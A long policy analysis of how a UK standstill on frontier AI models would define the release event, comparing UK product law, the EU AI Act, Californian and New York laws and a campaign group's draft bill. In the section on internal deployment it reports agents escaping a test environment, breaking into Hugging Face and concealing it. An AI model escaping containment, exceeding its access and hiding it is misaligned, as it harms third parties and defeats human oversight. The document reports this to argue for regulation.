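# Defining the release event for a UK standstill on frontier AI models

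## Where UK policy stands and how a frontier model reaches its users

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A standstill, or hold, is a legal order that stops a developer from releasing such a model while a public body reviews it. As of December 2026, no UK authority has the power to issue one. A committee of MPs wants the law to provide powers to halt a model's deployment, while ministers have so far relied on persuasion. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers on 12 October, "If you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system" (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026).

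In a statute with penalties, that wording would leave unclear which act is forbidden, though it is clear enough as advice. By the day the public first hears of a model, the developer's staff may have worked with it for weeks, an outside laboratory may have tested it, and a group of chosen companies may already depend on it. Any of these could count as release. The drafter of the order must therefore choose which act to forbid (the restricted act) and define the moment at which a developer performs it (the release event). Developers also keep changing their models after launch, so the drafter needs a test for whether a changed model must be reviewed again (the review trigger).

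### What a developer has when training ends

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights using a huge body of text and other data until the model produces useful answers. This takes an enormous amount of computation, but anyone can copy the finished file like any other. Whoever has the file and suitable computers can run the model and alter it.

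Most users never have a copy of the model's weights, which stay on the provider's servers. Users send requests to the model and get answers back, usually through a website or an app. Other software does this through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. Both are forms of hosted access, which lets the provider monitor requests, close an account or switch the model off for everyone.

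Several layers sit between the weights and the user. Safeguards are measures that limit misuse, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and checking who account holders are. A system prompt is standing instructions that the model receives before the user's input. A scaffold is software around the model that gives it tools, memory or repeated attempts at a task. The right scaffold turns a model that could only answer questions into an agent that can browse the web, run code and try again when something fails. The developer can change any of these layers in an afternoon without changing the weights, and doing so can greatly affect what users can do.

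Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further, usually with far less computation than the original training took. A hospital might fine-tune a model to read clinical notes, while someone else might fine-tune the same model to stop refusing requests for malware.

All this makes "the model" hard to define in a legal order. If the order identifies a model by its weights alone, the developer can add a powerful scaffold without breaching it. A product name is also imprecise, because one name may cover several sets of weights over a year.

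### From finished training to public use

The first users of a newly trained model are the developer's own staff, who measure what it can do and often also give it real work, such as writing the company's code. Using the model for real work inside the company, beyond testing, is internal deployment. Nobody outside the company has access, and the company can stop at any time, though stopping does not reverse what the model has already done. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for the House of Commons Library, describes a case from the summer of 2026 in which agents running on an OpenAI model escaped their test environment during an internal evaluation. They reached the internet, broke into the machine learning company Hugging Face and took steps to conceal it. An order against public launch would not have applied to that evaluation.

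Outside testers usually get access next. They may work for a government institute or a private evaluator, and their access is normally hosted and covered by an agreement with the developer. Some ask for a version with the safeguards off, because a refusal is little evidence of whether the model could have done the task. The group is small, and the developer can end its access. A drafter has to allow this step, because an order against supplying the model to "any other person" would forbid the testing that a review depends on.

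The developer may then give hosted access to trusted users, meaning selected companies or vetted professionals, before the general public or instead of it. This group can range from a handful of firms to many thousands of people. The developer can withdraw this access too, but it cannot take back what users have already obtained from the model, such as a list of flaws in somebody's software.

Most people use "release" to mean opening the API and the app to everyone. Anyone in a country the developer serves can then sign up, and the number of users may grow from hundreds to millions within days. This step is still technically reversible because the weights have not left the provider's control, but it is much harder to reverse commercially because customers start building on the model at once.

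Those customers include integrators, firms that build another company's model into their own products. A bank's help desk or a coding tool may run on a frontier model without its users knowing which one. Some integrators call the developer's API, while others go through a cloud company that runs the model on its own machines under contract. To withdraw the model at this stage, the developer has to involve other companies, each of which must replace it or switch off a feature.

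Some developers also publish the weights. Anyone can then download them, run them on their own machines where the developer can't monitor their use, fine-tune them and pass them on. The developer can remove the download page but can't delete the copies people have already made, so in practice publication can't be undone.

Some models do not pass through every stage. An open-weight developer may go from internal use to publication in a single day, without giving trusted users access first. Another developer may give trusted users access but never launch the model publicly. A definition based on "general availability" would therefore apply early in the life of some models, late in the life of others, and never to some.

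### Holds, recalls and shutdowns

A hold applies before the restricted act takes place. A recall applies afterwards and requires a developer to withdraw a model that people already use, for instance by closing the API and telling integrators to switch. An emergency shutdown also applies afterwards, but it is faster and cruder. It is meant to stop a running system during an incident, if necessary by turning off the computers.

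Politicians tend to discuss holds and recalls together, although the two call for different evidence and have different drawbacks. An authority that imposes a hold has only test results and forecasts to go on, or may not have finished its tests. By the time it orders a recall, it can point to what the model has done in use, but it takes away a model that businesses have come to rely on. Only a hold is of much use for models with published weights, because after publication there is no longer a single provider who could carry out a recall.

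The best-known British proposal so far is a shutdown power. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed it in an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill on the digital defences of essential services. According to Kelly, in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (2026), the amendment would create emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems, and Clement-Jones also wanted the government to shut down data centres when national security is under threat. The stated aim was to halt a "runaway system" before it could damage critical infrastructure. Such a power could be valuable, but a developer could still launch a finished but untested model, and ministers could not use a switch in a British data centre to stop a copy running in Texas.

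Whether an order acts as a hold or a recall depends on whether it arrives before or after release. If a developer opens its API at nine in the morning and the order arrives at noon, the order is in effect a recall, even if it is called a hold. The drafter can deal with this by making the hold automatic, so that it binds as soon as a model qualifies for review, or by requiring notice some days before launch. Both solutions need a release event with a definite time.

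### What the UK has in place

In the 2024 election campaign, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Rough records that the King's Speech that year contained a similar commitment. No bill followed under Keir Starmer, and none has so far under his successor as prime minister, Andy Burnham. Parliament passed the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly on harms from illegal AI-generated content. Ministers had not used that power by mid-October, and its focus on illegal content makes it a poor basis for a general hold on new models.

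The UK has the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that the previous government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It tests frontier models before and after release, by voluntary agreement with their developers. Narayan's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a written statement to the Commons on 12 October, said that AISI had more than 100 technical specialists and argued that government could not leave the assessment of risks to the companies alone. Because testing is voluntary, however, a company can decline to hand over a model, or hand it over and then ignore the findings. Constantin's *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (2026) reports that AISI recently found that two OpenAI tools had broken its hardest hacking test in five hours. AISI had no legal power to restrict either tool.

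Narayan has shown little enthusiasm for a dedicated law. At the Labour conference in the autumn he declined to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to Breese, in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026). He argued partly that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, thought this was an overstatement, because a developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a civil suit from the owners but is not banned from training. Even if Narayan were right, his argument would not address release, because it concerns where companies build models, and British users get theirs from abroad.

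The government has instead turned to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The Bill tightens security rules for services such as health, energy and water, extends them to data centres and managed IT providers, and requires those it covers to report serious attacks within 24 hours. On 12 October ministers said they would explore using the Bill and the rules around it against AI risks, including loss of control, where an autonomous system evades human oversight. On 19 October they tabled an AI amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment is meant to help the government learn how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent repeats, and that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry will follow.

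Smith reads the clause much more broadly in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to it. On this reading, an AI developer anywhere in the world could count as a critical supplier once an energy company or a data centre uses its model or builds on its published weights. The government could then inspect the developer, test its systems, require it to test its models and impose sanctions if it refused.

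On the modest reading, the clause deals with incidents, so it plainly does not cover release. Smith's reading comes a good deal closer because it includes compulsory testing, but Smith describes no power to keep a model off the market while the tests run. The powers would also depend on a model's place in the supply chain of an essential service, which it normally gains only after release. A new model that no British utility has yet adopted would therefore seem to fall outside the clause, however capable it was. Secondary legislation could change this, since it will contain much of the detail.

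The Bill is also not yet law. The government introduced it in the Commons in 2025, after years of preparation. *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026) gave 24 November as the date of a major vote. On 30 November, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) still said that the government "will pass" the Bill, and announced one more amendment, a commitment to review whether the new rules should cover government services.

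### The committee's ten gaps and the government's reply

The fullest parliamentary account of what is missing came on 18 November, in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, with Labour's Liam Byrne in the chair. It found that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, and it identified ten gaps:

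1. no definitions of acceptable harm or thresholds of risk
2. no statutory power to get access to models
3. no independent verification of developers' safety claims
4. weak controls on internal use, training and containment
5. no requirement for evidence of safety before release
6. no mandatory reporting of incidents
7. no power to restrict or halt deployment
8. weak safeguards for irreversible release
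9. inadequate liability and redress
10. too little protection for whistleblowers

A working standstill would have to close at least three of these gaps. The reviewing body needs access to the model and evidence to review, and somebody needs the power to delay a release. AISI currently relies on voluntary cooperation, which the committee said does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

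In the same list, the committee asks for safety evidence before "release" but for a power to halt "deployment", a word it also applies to a developer's internal use of a model before release. A statute that copied both words could create a duty to produce evidence that begins at public launch and a power to halt that begins months earlier, when the model is in use inside the company. Some might want that difference, but it should be deliberate.

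The committee did not think one law would be enough, so it set out five approaches that it expects to work together: targeted legislation on known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. It also acknowledged that firms based in the United States and China build most of the advanced models, outside the UK's jurisdiction. A select committee can only make recommendations, and by convention the government has two months to respond.

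On 30 November Burnham called for international agreement on four guardrails, one of which is that independent experts can check how developers manage risks. The Prime Minister's Office presented the agreement as an aim for the UK's G20 presidency in 2027 and, for now, offered companies AISI's help with evaluation. Within the following week Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, said in a speech that testing before release should become the norm. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that such testing should not become a legal duty.

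His main reason was that Britain might legislate and find it had "lost access to the frontier models", in words that Constantin quotes. He added that no country could pass such a law on its own, and that rules with nobody to regulate are as bad as having all the players and no rules. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) also reports him saying that frontier development takes place mostly in the United States and China. Constantin, citing The Guardian, reports a narrower worry among officials that AISI could lose the early access American companies now give it voluntarily if a new regulator is created.

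There is some evidence that developers hold models back from particular countries. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI that found developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Smith blames regulatory friction. But the UK had no frontier AI law, so its figure is little help in predicting how much worse a standstill would make things. It does suggest that developers can realistically leave Britain out of a launch, and the wording of the restricted act will affect how attractive that is. An order that forbids only supply to UK users would encourage developers to launch elsewhere first, while one that forbids launch anywhere would be hard to enforce against a company in California.

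Byrne's answer to Reynolds, in Constantin's paraphrase, is that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. This is a more modest claim than control over how Americans build their models, and probably easier to defend. It also defines the restricted act narrowly, as a sale, which excludes publishing weights for free or giving a British laboratory a free preview.

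## How existing laws word the act they restrict

Most product laws restrict more than sales. UK product safety law also covers gifts, loans and hire, and EU law covers products that a company gives away. A drafter who finds Byrne's version too narrow could borrow other wording, mainly from UK product safety law, the EU's AI Act, two American state laws and a draft bill by a British campaign group.

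Legislators wrote most of these wordings for other purposes, which affects how well they would work in a standstill. In UK product law, the verb defines what a trader must stop doing. In California, it only sets a company's deadline for publishing a report, so vague wording does little harm because a cautious developer can publish early. Under an order backed by prison or a large fine, whether somebody has committed an offence could depend on the same vague wording.

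### Supplying goods under UK product safety law

UK authorities can already block the supply of goods while they investigate. Under section 14 of the Consumer Protection Act 1987, an enforcement authority, often a council's trading standards service, can serve a suspension notice when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of safety rules. For up to six months, the trader may not supply the goods, offer or agree to supply them, or expose them for supply without the authority's consent.

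A ban on supply alone would let a trader take orders and sign contracts before supplying anything. Also banning "offering", "agreeing" to supply and "exposing for supply" prevents this, and these terms apply fairly well to AI. A developer might "offer" a model by opening a waiting list with a launch date and a price. It would "agree" to supply the model by signing a contract with a cloud company to host it from the following month. Listing the model in an online catalogue could count as "exposing for supply", though the phrase suggests a shop window. A standstill that covered these steps would keep customers from making plans around a model that may never be released.

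Section 13 of the same Act also lets the Secretary of State forbid a trader to possess unsafe goods for supply. A shopkeeper can comply by sending the stock back. But "possess" is a poor verb for the standstill to copy, because a developer that has trained a model and means to launch it possesses it for supply from the first day, and could comply only by deleting the weights or abandoning the launch.

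Section 46 of the Consumer Protection Act 1987, in its 1996 text, defines "supply" broadly. It includes selling, hiring out, lending, exchanging and giving goods away, as long as the supplier acts in the course of a business. But renewing a hire or a loan is not a further supply. If hosted access resembles hire, a notice that arrived after launch would stop new customers from signing up but let existing subscribers keep renewing each month.

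The conditions in section 14 suit frontier AI less well than its verbs do. The authority must suspect that someone has broken a safety rule, and the UK has no such rules for frontier models. If nobody has broken one, the authority must compensate anyone with an interest in the goods for the loss the notice caused, unless that person's neglect or default prompted it. That loss might be modest for a kettle importer, but a frontier developer could claim months of lost revenue. When a standstill is used to check whether a model is safe, the review will often conclude that it is, so copying the compensation clause would make every such review a financial risk for the reviewing body.

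### Whether a hosted model counts as goods

All this applies only to goods. The Consumer Protection Act defines goods to include substances, growing crops, ships, aircraft and vehicles. The list is not exhaustive, but everything in it is physical, and it does not mention software. Parliament used express words where it wanted the Act to go further. The part on liability for defective products covers "goods or electricity", and the definition of supply extends to the service that delivers gas or water, but the Act has no such extension for computing.

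In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), a case about faulty council software, one appeal judge drew a similar distinction. The judge thought that a disk carrying a program was goods but that the program itself was not. On that view, a company that sends a customer a hard drive containing model weights supplies goods, while a company that offers the same weights for download may not. Hosted access is even less likely to count as supplying goods, because the customer receives no copy of the model.

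The General Product Safety Regulations 2005 cover any product that consumers are likely to use and that a business supplies or makes available, for payment or free. This includes products that consumers use themselves as part of a service. The government's examples, in *Product safety checks and balances on developing policy and legislation*, are gym equipment and restaurant highchairs. The regulations exclude equipment that service providers use themselves to supply a service, such as a vehicle that carries passengers.

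A chatbot seems more like a bus than a treadmill, though a court could reasonably disagree. The user directs it, as with a treadmill, and can make it do things the provider never intended. But the provider runs the machinery, keeps it on its own premises and can stop it at any moment, as a bus company can. The regulations have a second limit, which matters more for a standstill: they protect only consumers. A model that a developer offers only to banks and security firms would probably fall outside them, even if it could hack into a power station.

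Their suspension notice, under regulation 11, is close in purpose to a standstill. It has no six-month cap and lasts "for the period needed to organise appropriate safety evaluations, checks and controls". It bars placing a product on the market as well as supplying it, but the authority can again serve it only if it suspects a breach.

Lawyers disagree about whether the current product safety regime excludes software. Taylor Wessing's *All change for the UK's product safety regime* (2026) describes the current law as ambiguous and predicts that new regulations will settle the question by expressly covering software. Ministers would make these regulations under the Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025, which lets them set requirements for a product's components, "whether tangible or intangible", and counts software as an intangible component.

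However, the product itself must be tangible, as Jones Day's *Product Regulation and Metrology Bill Receives Royal Assent* (2025) points out. Ministers could therefore regulate the model inside a household robot but not the same model offered through a website. The government's consultation paper *The UK's new product safety framework* (2026) likewise explains that the Act lets ministers regulate AI built into a physical item, but not AI "in its own right". Regulations cannot go further than the Act that authorises them, so even if they provided the clarity that Taylor Wessing expects, they would not cover a hosted frontier model.

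The 2025 Act is also likely to lead to the repeal of section 14. A late Lords text of the *Product Regulation and Metrology Bill* deleted the whole part of the 1987 Act that contains it. The Act's changes to the 1987 Act did not take effect with the rest in July 2025, and section 14 was still on the statute book in August 2026. The Lords text replaced "supply" with "marketing", which covers advertising as well as supply, and allowed regulations to create notices forbidding the "marketing or use" of a product. "Use" would be a large addition for AI, because a company can use a model without giving it to anyone.

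In March 2026 ministers proposed a power that looks much more like a standstill. Their second consultation paper, *The UK's new core product regulation market surveillance and enforcement framework* (2026), describes a temporary measure restricting the "supply, sale, or online listing" of a product. The Secretary of State could impose it without any breach, where a product might pose a serious risk to consumers but there is too little evidence to tell. It would last for a fixed time or until the producer had supplied enough evidence of safety. This is the best British template available for a hold, and it confirms that the problem with product law is that it covers tangible products. A standstill statute could use the same verbs and trigger but apply them to frontier models.

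### Placing on the market under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, explicitly covers general-purpose AI models and splits release into separate acts. "Making available on the market" means supplying a model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. "Placing on the market" means making a model available on the EU market for the first time.

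The Act also defines "putting into service" as supplying an AI system for first use, either directly to the organisation that will use it or for the supplier's own use. An AI system is the working product around a model, such as a chatbot. Because the definition mentions only systems, it is unclear how far it covers a developer's own use of a bare model.

A company that publishes weights commercially makes its model available even if it charges nothing. A researcher who uploads a model as a hobby might not count as doing so. This gap is probably small for frontier models because they cost so much to train.

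The word "first" causes more trouble. It hardly matters for physical goods, because the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to product law, applies the test to each individual item. A manufacturer places every toaster on the market separately, so the test keeps applying for as long as the factory runs. But a hosted model has no individual items, because one set of weights serves every customer, so the developer places it on the market only once.

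Suppose a developer gives a single Dutch bank paid access to a new model in March and opens the API to everyone in May. The March contract is very likely the first making available, so the May launch is not, although the number of users may rise from a few hundred to many millions. This is workable under the EU rules because, from March onwards, the provider must keep its documentation up to date, assess risks and report incidents. A standstill imposes no continuing duties once the model is cleared. If the reviewing body cleared the model for one bank in March, it would have no later opportunity to stop the public launch.

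If the law drops "first" and restricts "making available", a developer performs the restricted act again with each new customer. That is useful while a hold is in force, because it covers every route to every user, but the statute then needs another way to end the restriction, such as a decision by the reviewing body or a fixed time limit. A drafter could also keep "first" and apply it to particular steps, so that first making a model available to any outside customer and first making it available to the public are separate events.

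The test is also territorial. A model that Americans have used since January reaches the EU market only when its developer offers it there. A British copy of the definition would work the same way, so it would give developers an incentive to launch outside the UK first.

The definitions don't explain which technical routes count, so the European Commission has filled this in with guidelines for providers. Its list of ways to place a model on the market includes:

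- an API
- a download
- a cloud service
- integration into an application
- use in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU

The last item is surprising because it apparently means a developer can place a model on the market without giving anyone outside the company access to it. A lawyer would be unlikely to infer this from the words "first making available" and "supply" alone. The Commission acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. A British drafter who wants such a list could put it in the statute itself, perhaps in a schedule that ministers can amend when developers find new routes to users.

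The EU has one trigger that does not depend on release. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 operations of training compute, or of it becoming known that the model will. For most frontier models this happens well before launch. The provider does not have to wait for a reply, so the notice causes no delay, but it gives the regulator the early warning that a standstill would need.

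Article 93 allows the Commission, where "necessary and appropriate", to request that a provider restrict the making available of a model, withdraw it or recall it. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm, may first open a dialogue in which the provider can offer commitments. A provider that refuses the request risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to fine providers of these models since 2 August 2026.

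Article 93 restricts "making available", not just "first making available", so the Commission can use it long after launch and more than once. It is less clear whether the Commission can use the power before launch. The Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market, so a developer that has not yet launched in Europe is arguably not a provider. But the notification duty would make little sense if nobody were a provider until launch. The Act also defines "withdrawal" and "recall" only for AI systems, not for models, so it is unclear what a recall of downloaded weights would require. A UK power meant as a hold should avoid the doubt about who counts as a provider by applying to anyone who has developed a frontier model or controls one.

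### Deploying under the Californian and New York laws

American legislators prefer the verb "deploy". California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. The law defines deploying a frontier model as making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The definition excludes making the model available to a third party primarily for developing or evaluating it.

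Under this definition, one outside customer is enough, so it does not matter whether a launch is public. "Use" covers an API, "combination with other software" covers a firm that builds the model into its own product, and "modification" and "copying" apply to published weights. The law does not require a sale or a commercial activity. The exclusion also allows the outside testing that a review depends on.

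The weakness of SB 53's exclusion is the phrase "primary purpose". A developer might invite 200 companies to try a new model in their daily work and send back bug reports. The companies would get months of real use from the model, but because the developer would also learn about it, both sides could call the arrangement an evaluation. Whether it counts as one matters little under SB 53, but under a standstill a developer would have a strong reason to describe every early customer as a tester. A UK version could limit the exclusion to testers who may not use the model's output for anything except testing.

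The definition also excludes the developer's own use, since no third party is involved. SB 53 addresses the risks of internal use through separate reports to the state.

In California, a developer must publish a transparency report before, or at the same time as, it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. It can therefore publish the report and open the API at the same moment. The definition of "deploy" does not include the word "first", but the duty applies to a "new" model, and that word has much the same effect as "first" does in Europe. Once a model is no longer new, a much wider launch does not by itself require another report.

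New York's legislature came closer to a real prohibition in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill defined "deploy" as using the model or making it "foreseeably available" to third parties, with exceptions for training, evaluation and complying with the law. A company that ran the model for its own business would therefore have deployed it, even if it had no outside customers.

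Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. The amendments removed the ban and brought the text close to California's, and the amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The abandoned version is more instructive for a British drafter because it banned the act it defined and so had to name the exceptions. The word "foreseeably" is also useful, because it would cover a developer that gives a model to one partner knowing that the partner will pass it on.

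### Deploying, operating and "a specified activity" in the ControlAI draft

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* is a full draft statute from a campaign group that wants to prohibit superintelligence. It covers AI systems that could seriously damage UK security by neutralising or getting round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Intentionally "deploying" or "operating" such a system is an offence. Individuals face up to life imprisonment, and companies face a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

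The draft defines "action" and "person" in its interpretation clause but does not define either of the two verbs on which the offence depends. In ordinary English "operating" probably includes running a system inside the company that built it, so the pair covers more than California's "deploy". It may also cover too much, because the draft makes no exception for outside evaluators and describes inspectors as people who may "operate, test and interact with" a system. A defence lawyer could reply that the draft mentions testing separately from operating, so testing must be something else, but evaluators facing life imprisonment should not have to rely on that argument.

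The offence is narrower than its verbs suggest, because it applies only where a substantial part of the technical, computational, operational or organisational steps takes place in the UK. A company that runs a system in Texas for a user in Leeds probably does not meet that test. "Supply" would cover this case better, since a drafter can tie it to the customer's location.

ControlAI also proposes two kinds of order that avoid having to choose a verb for the restricted act. A suspension notice from the Home Secretary can require a person to "cease a specified activity" or to stop using specified systems or equipment. The Home Secretary must reasonably believe that the person has broken the law or is likely to, and that continuing the activity risks contributing to the development of superintelligence. The second condition makes the notice an awkward way to stop a launch, because a finished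 model has already been developed. The Home Secretary would have to argue that releasing the model helps someone build the next one.

The draft's emergency direction fits a standstill better because it requires no breach. The Home Secretary can issue one when a system's ability in, say, cyberattack or weapons development has reached or is approaching a level that poses a material risk to UK security. A direction lasts for up to six months, and the Home Secretary can renew it after giving Parliament reasons. Before issuing one, the Home Secretary must consider whether less restrictive measures would be adequate. That duty favours naming a narrow activity, such as new sign-ups, rather than everything the developer does with the model.

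### A fixed verb compared with a named activity

A fixed verb lets a developer's lawyers work out months ahead whether a planned preview or partnership would count as release. It also lets Parliament make the hold automatic, since everyone knows in advance which act starts it. But the wording is rigid, so developers will structure their launches around it, and a court may have to decide whether a 1987 phrase about shop goods describes a cloud catalogue.

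An order that names the activity can fit the case exactly. It might stop a developer from opening its API to the UK public while letting a hospital trial continue, and it can cover a kind of release that nobody had thought of when the bill passed. But it works only if the authority learns of the plan and writes the order before the developer acts. Two companies that do the same thing may also receive differently worded orders, and they could challenge each difference in court.

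Section 14 of the Consumer Protection Act already combines the two approaches. The statute specifies the restricted acts, and the authority can consent to particular acts on conditions. A similar rule for frontier models would automatically bar a fairly broad range of acts, with permission available for named activities such as outside testing. The developer would have to explain what it wants to do, so the authority would not have to race to find out. Some harmless uses would have to wait for permission, so the authority would need to be able to answer within days. Risking that delay still seems better than risking an order that comes after the weights are online.

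The table applies each wording to five acts. It assumes the model is powerful enough to fall under the relevant law. Several entries are interpretations of untested text.

| Wording | Public API | Trusted users | Product integration | Published weights | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying goods, or offering, agreeing or exposing for supply (UK, 1987) | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not | Only inside physical goods | Doubtful for a download; yes on a disk | No |
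| Supplying a consumer product or placing it on the market (UK, 2005) | Doubtful | Not if all are professionals | Yes, inside a physical consumer product | Doubtful | No |
| Marketing or use of a tangible product (UK, 2025) | No | No | Only inside a physical product | No | No, unless inside a physical product |
| Placing on the market (EU) | Yes, if first | Probably, if first | Yes, if first | Yes, if first | Only if essential to a service for others or if it affects people's rights |
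| Making available on the market (EU, Article 93) | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Deploying (California) | Yes | Yes, unless mainly for evaluation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deploying (New York, as passed in June 2025) | Yes | Yes, unless for evaluation | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless for training or evaluation |
| Deploying or operating (ControlAI draft) | Probably, if run in the UK | Probably, if run in the UK | Probably, if run in the UK | Unclear | Probably, if run in the UK |
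| A specified activity (ControlAI draft) | If the order names it | If the order names it | If the order names it | If the order names it in time | If the order names it |

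## Public launch in the UK: APIs, apps and other firms' products

A public launch is the most obvious kind of release, and EU and Californian law both clearly cover it. Stopping one is still harder than it sounds, because large developers usually add the new model to an existing app and API with many British users, who can select it the next time they log in.

### What a hold stops and what can continue

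A ban on new accounts would miss most of the launch and shut out people who only want an older model. It makes more sense to forbid the developer to use the held model to answer UK users, including those with existing accounts, while the hold lasts.

A program that calls an API normally specifies which model it wants, so the developer can refuse requests for the held model from UK accounts. But developers also commonly offer names that always point to the newest version, so a British firm's software could switch to the held model without anyone at the firm changing the code. Many apps also choose a model for the user, sending easy questions to a cheap model and hard questions to a strong one under a single product name. The order should therefore cover the held model under any name, including when the provider's own software selects it.

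The developer's website, phone app and coding tools need the same treatment. The developer only has to switch off the new model for UK users. Removing the whole app from British app stores would be excessive, because it would remove the older models too. The order also doesn't need to cover text that the model wrote earlier and the developer then published, such as a sample report, because its readers can't direct the model.

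The previous model can stay in service during a hold, so a British business keeps what it had the day before and misses only the improvement. This makes a hold much less disruptive, but it also gives the developer an incentive to release the improvement as an "update" to the old model.

Contracts already signed can stand, but the developer can't perform the part that calls for the held model. A statute that forbids "agreeing to supply", as section 14 of the Consumer Protection Act 1987 does for goods, would also stop the developer from signing new contracts to supply it. English law often excuses a party whose performance has become illegal, but foreign law will govern many of these contracts, and a customer could argue that a ban of a few weeks doesn't excuse the developer. It would help if the statute said that a developer who obeys a hold is not in breach of contract, at least where the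 law of any part of the UK governs the contract.

Developers should remain free to announce a model while it is held. Published test results, safety findings and research papers give reviewers and outside scientists something to check. Banning announcements would also interfere with freedom of expression and achieve little, since people in the UK could still read those published abroad. The statute can instead prohibit taking orders. A developer could lawfully say "We have built this model and the UK is reviewing it", but "reserve your place for 1 March at £20 a month" would be an offer to supply.

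### When a model arrives inside another firm's product

A model can reach British users through a cloud reseller, an office suite or a phone maker, even if its developer has launched nothing in Britain under its own name.

Microsoft Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, is a current example. It offers models from several developers, including the American company Anthropic's Claude models. According to Microsoft's documentation, earlier in 2026 Claude was on by default for most commercial customers, but in the UK, the EU and the European Free Trade Association (EFTA) countries it was off until an administrator opted in. An exception was a separate setting for Claude in Microsoft's office apps, initially Excel and PowerPoint, which was on by default for British organisations that joined after 25 March.

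Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December* that Microsoft is due to turn Claude on in Copilot for every UK organisation that has not chosen a setting. Administrators can still turn it off. No new model launches that day, and British customers could have had Claude in Copilot months ago by opting in, but the number of British workers with access to it may rise sharply. A test based on first availability would not count the 9 December change as a release, because the release took place when the first administrator opted in.

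The December change leaves out Anthropic's most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Constantin adds that these stay off by default everywhere, and that administrators must opt in to them separately because Anthropic keeps the data, mostly for up to 30 days. A frontier hold would therefore have to cover models available by opt-in as well as those Microsoft turns on for everyone. Otherwise, any organisation could still get the strongest models if its administrator opted in.

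An integrator can also add a new model to its products within days. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and on 11 November Microsoft's *Available today* (2026) announced that the model was rolling out in two Copilot products and warned that availability might vary by region. A reviewing body that waited for the model to appear in office software before dealing with the integrator would have had two days from the launch.

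It is hard to say which company supplies Claude to a Copilot customer, because the terms differ by model. For the ordinary Claude models, Microsoft's terms apply and Anthropic is a subprocessor, a contractor that handles customers' data under Microsoft's oversight. For Fable 5, Microsoft refers customers to Anthropic's commercial terms. Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) quotes Microsoft as saying that Anthropic stores the data from such models and that the customer's agreement with Microsoft does not cover it. If "supplier" means the company whose terms the customer accepts, Microsoft supplies the ordinary Claude models in Copilot and Anthropic supplies Fable 5.

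A drafter would do better to define the supplier as anyone who can stop the model from answering UK users, because where the model runs doesn't settle who supplies it either. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an advisory firm's guide, explained in June that Copilot sent Claude requests to Anthropic's servers in Amazon or Google data centres, mainly in the United States, while OpenAI's models ran in Azure, Microsoft's own cloud. Anthropic could stop Claude in Copilot by refusing Microsoft's requests. Microsoft could probably act fastest to stop a model that runs in Azure.

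### Binding the developer, the integrator or both

An order that binds only the developer has the advantage of applying to few companies. Perhaps a dozen worldwide train frontier models, and each knows months ahead what it will launch and can refuse to serve its customers. But when a request comes from an integrator's server, the developer often can't tell whether the user is in the UK. Under threat of a heavy fine, it might withdraw the model from that integrator worldwide, which is far more than a UK hold requires, or it might rely on the integrator's promise not to serve UK users, without knowing whether it is kept.

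Integrators know more about their customers. Microsoft holds its customers' addresses, and its separate defaults for the UK, the EU and everywhere else show that it can treat British organisations differently. Large integrators also tend to have British subsidiaries and revenue, so a UK regulator can fine them. But there are thousands of smaller integrators, and a three-person company that sells software to dentists may not know which model it is using at any given time. An order that binds only integrators also wouldn't cover the developer's own app.

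The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for providers divide responsibility between a model's developer and the integrator that builds it into a product. If the developer supplies the model to an integrator inside the EU, the developer has placed it on the market and carries the legal duties for it. If the integrator is outside the EU, the model reaches the market when the integrator brings a product containing it into the EU. The developer is still responsible unless it has excluded the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way" from the model's distribution and use, including use inside other firms' products. In that case, the integrator becomes the provider of the model.

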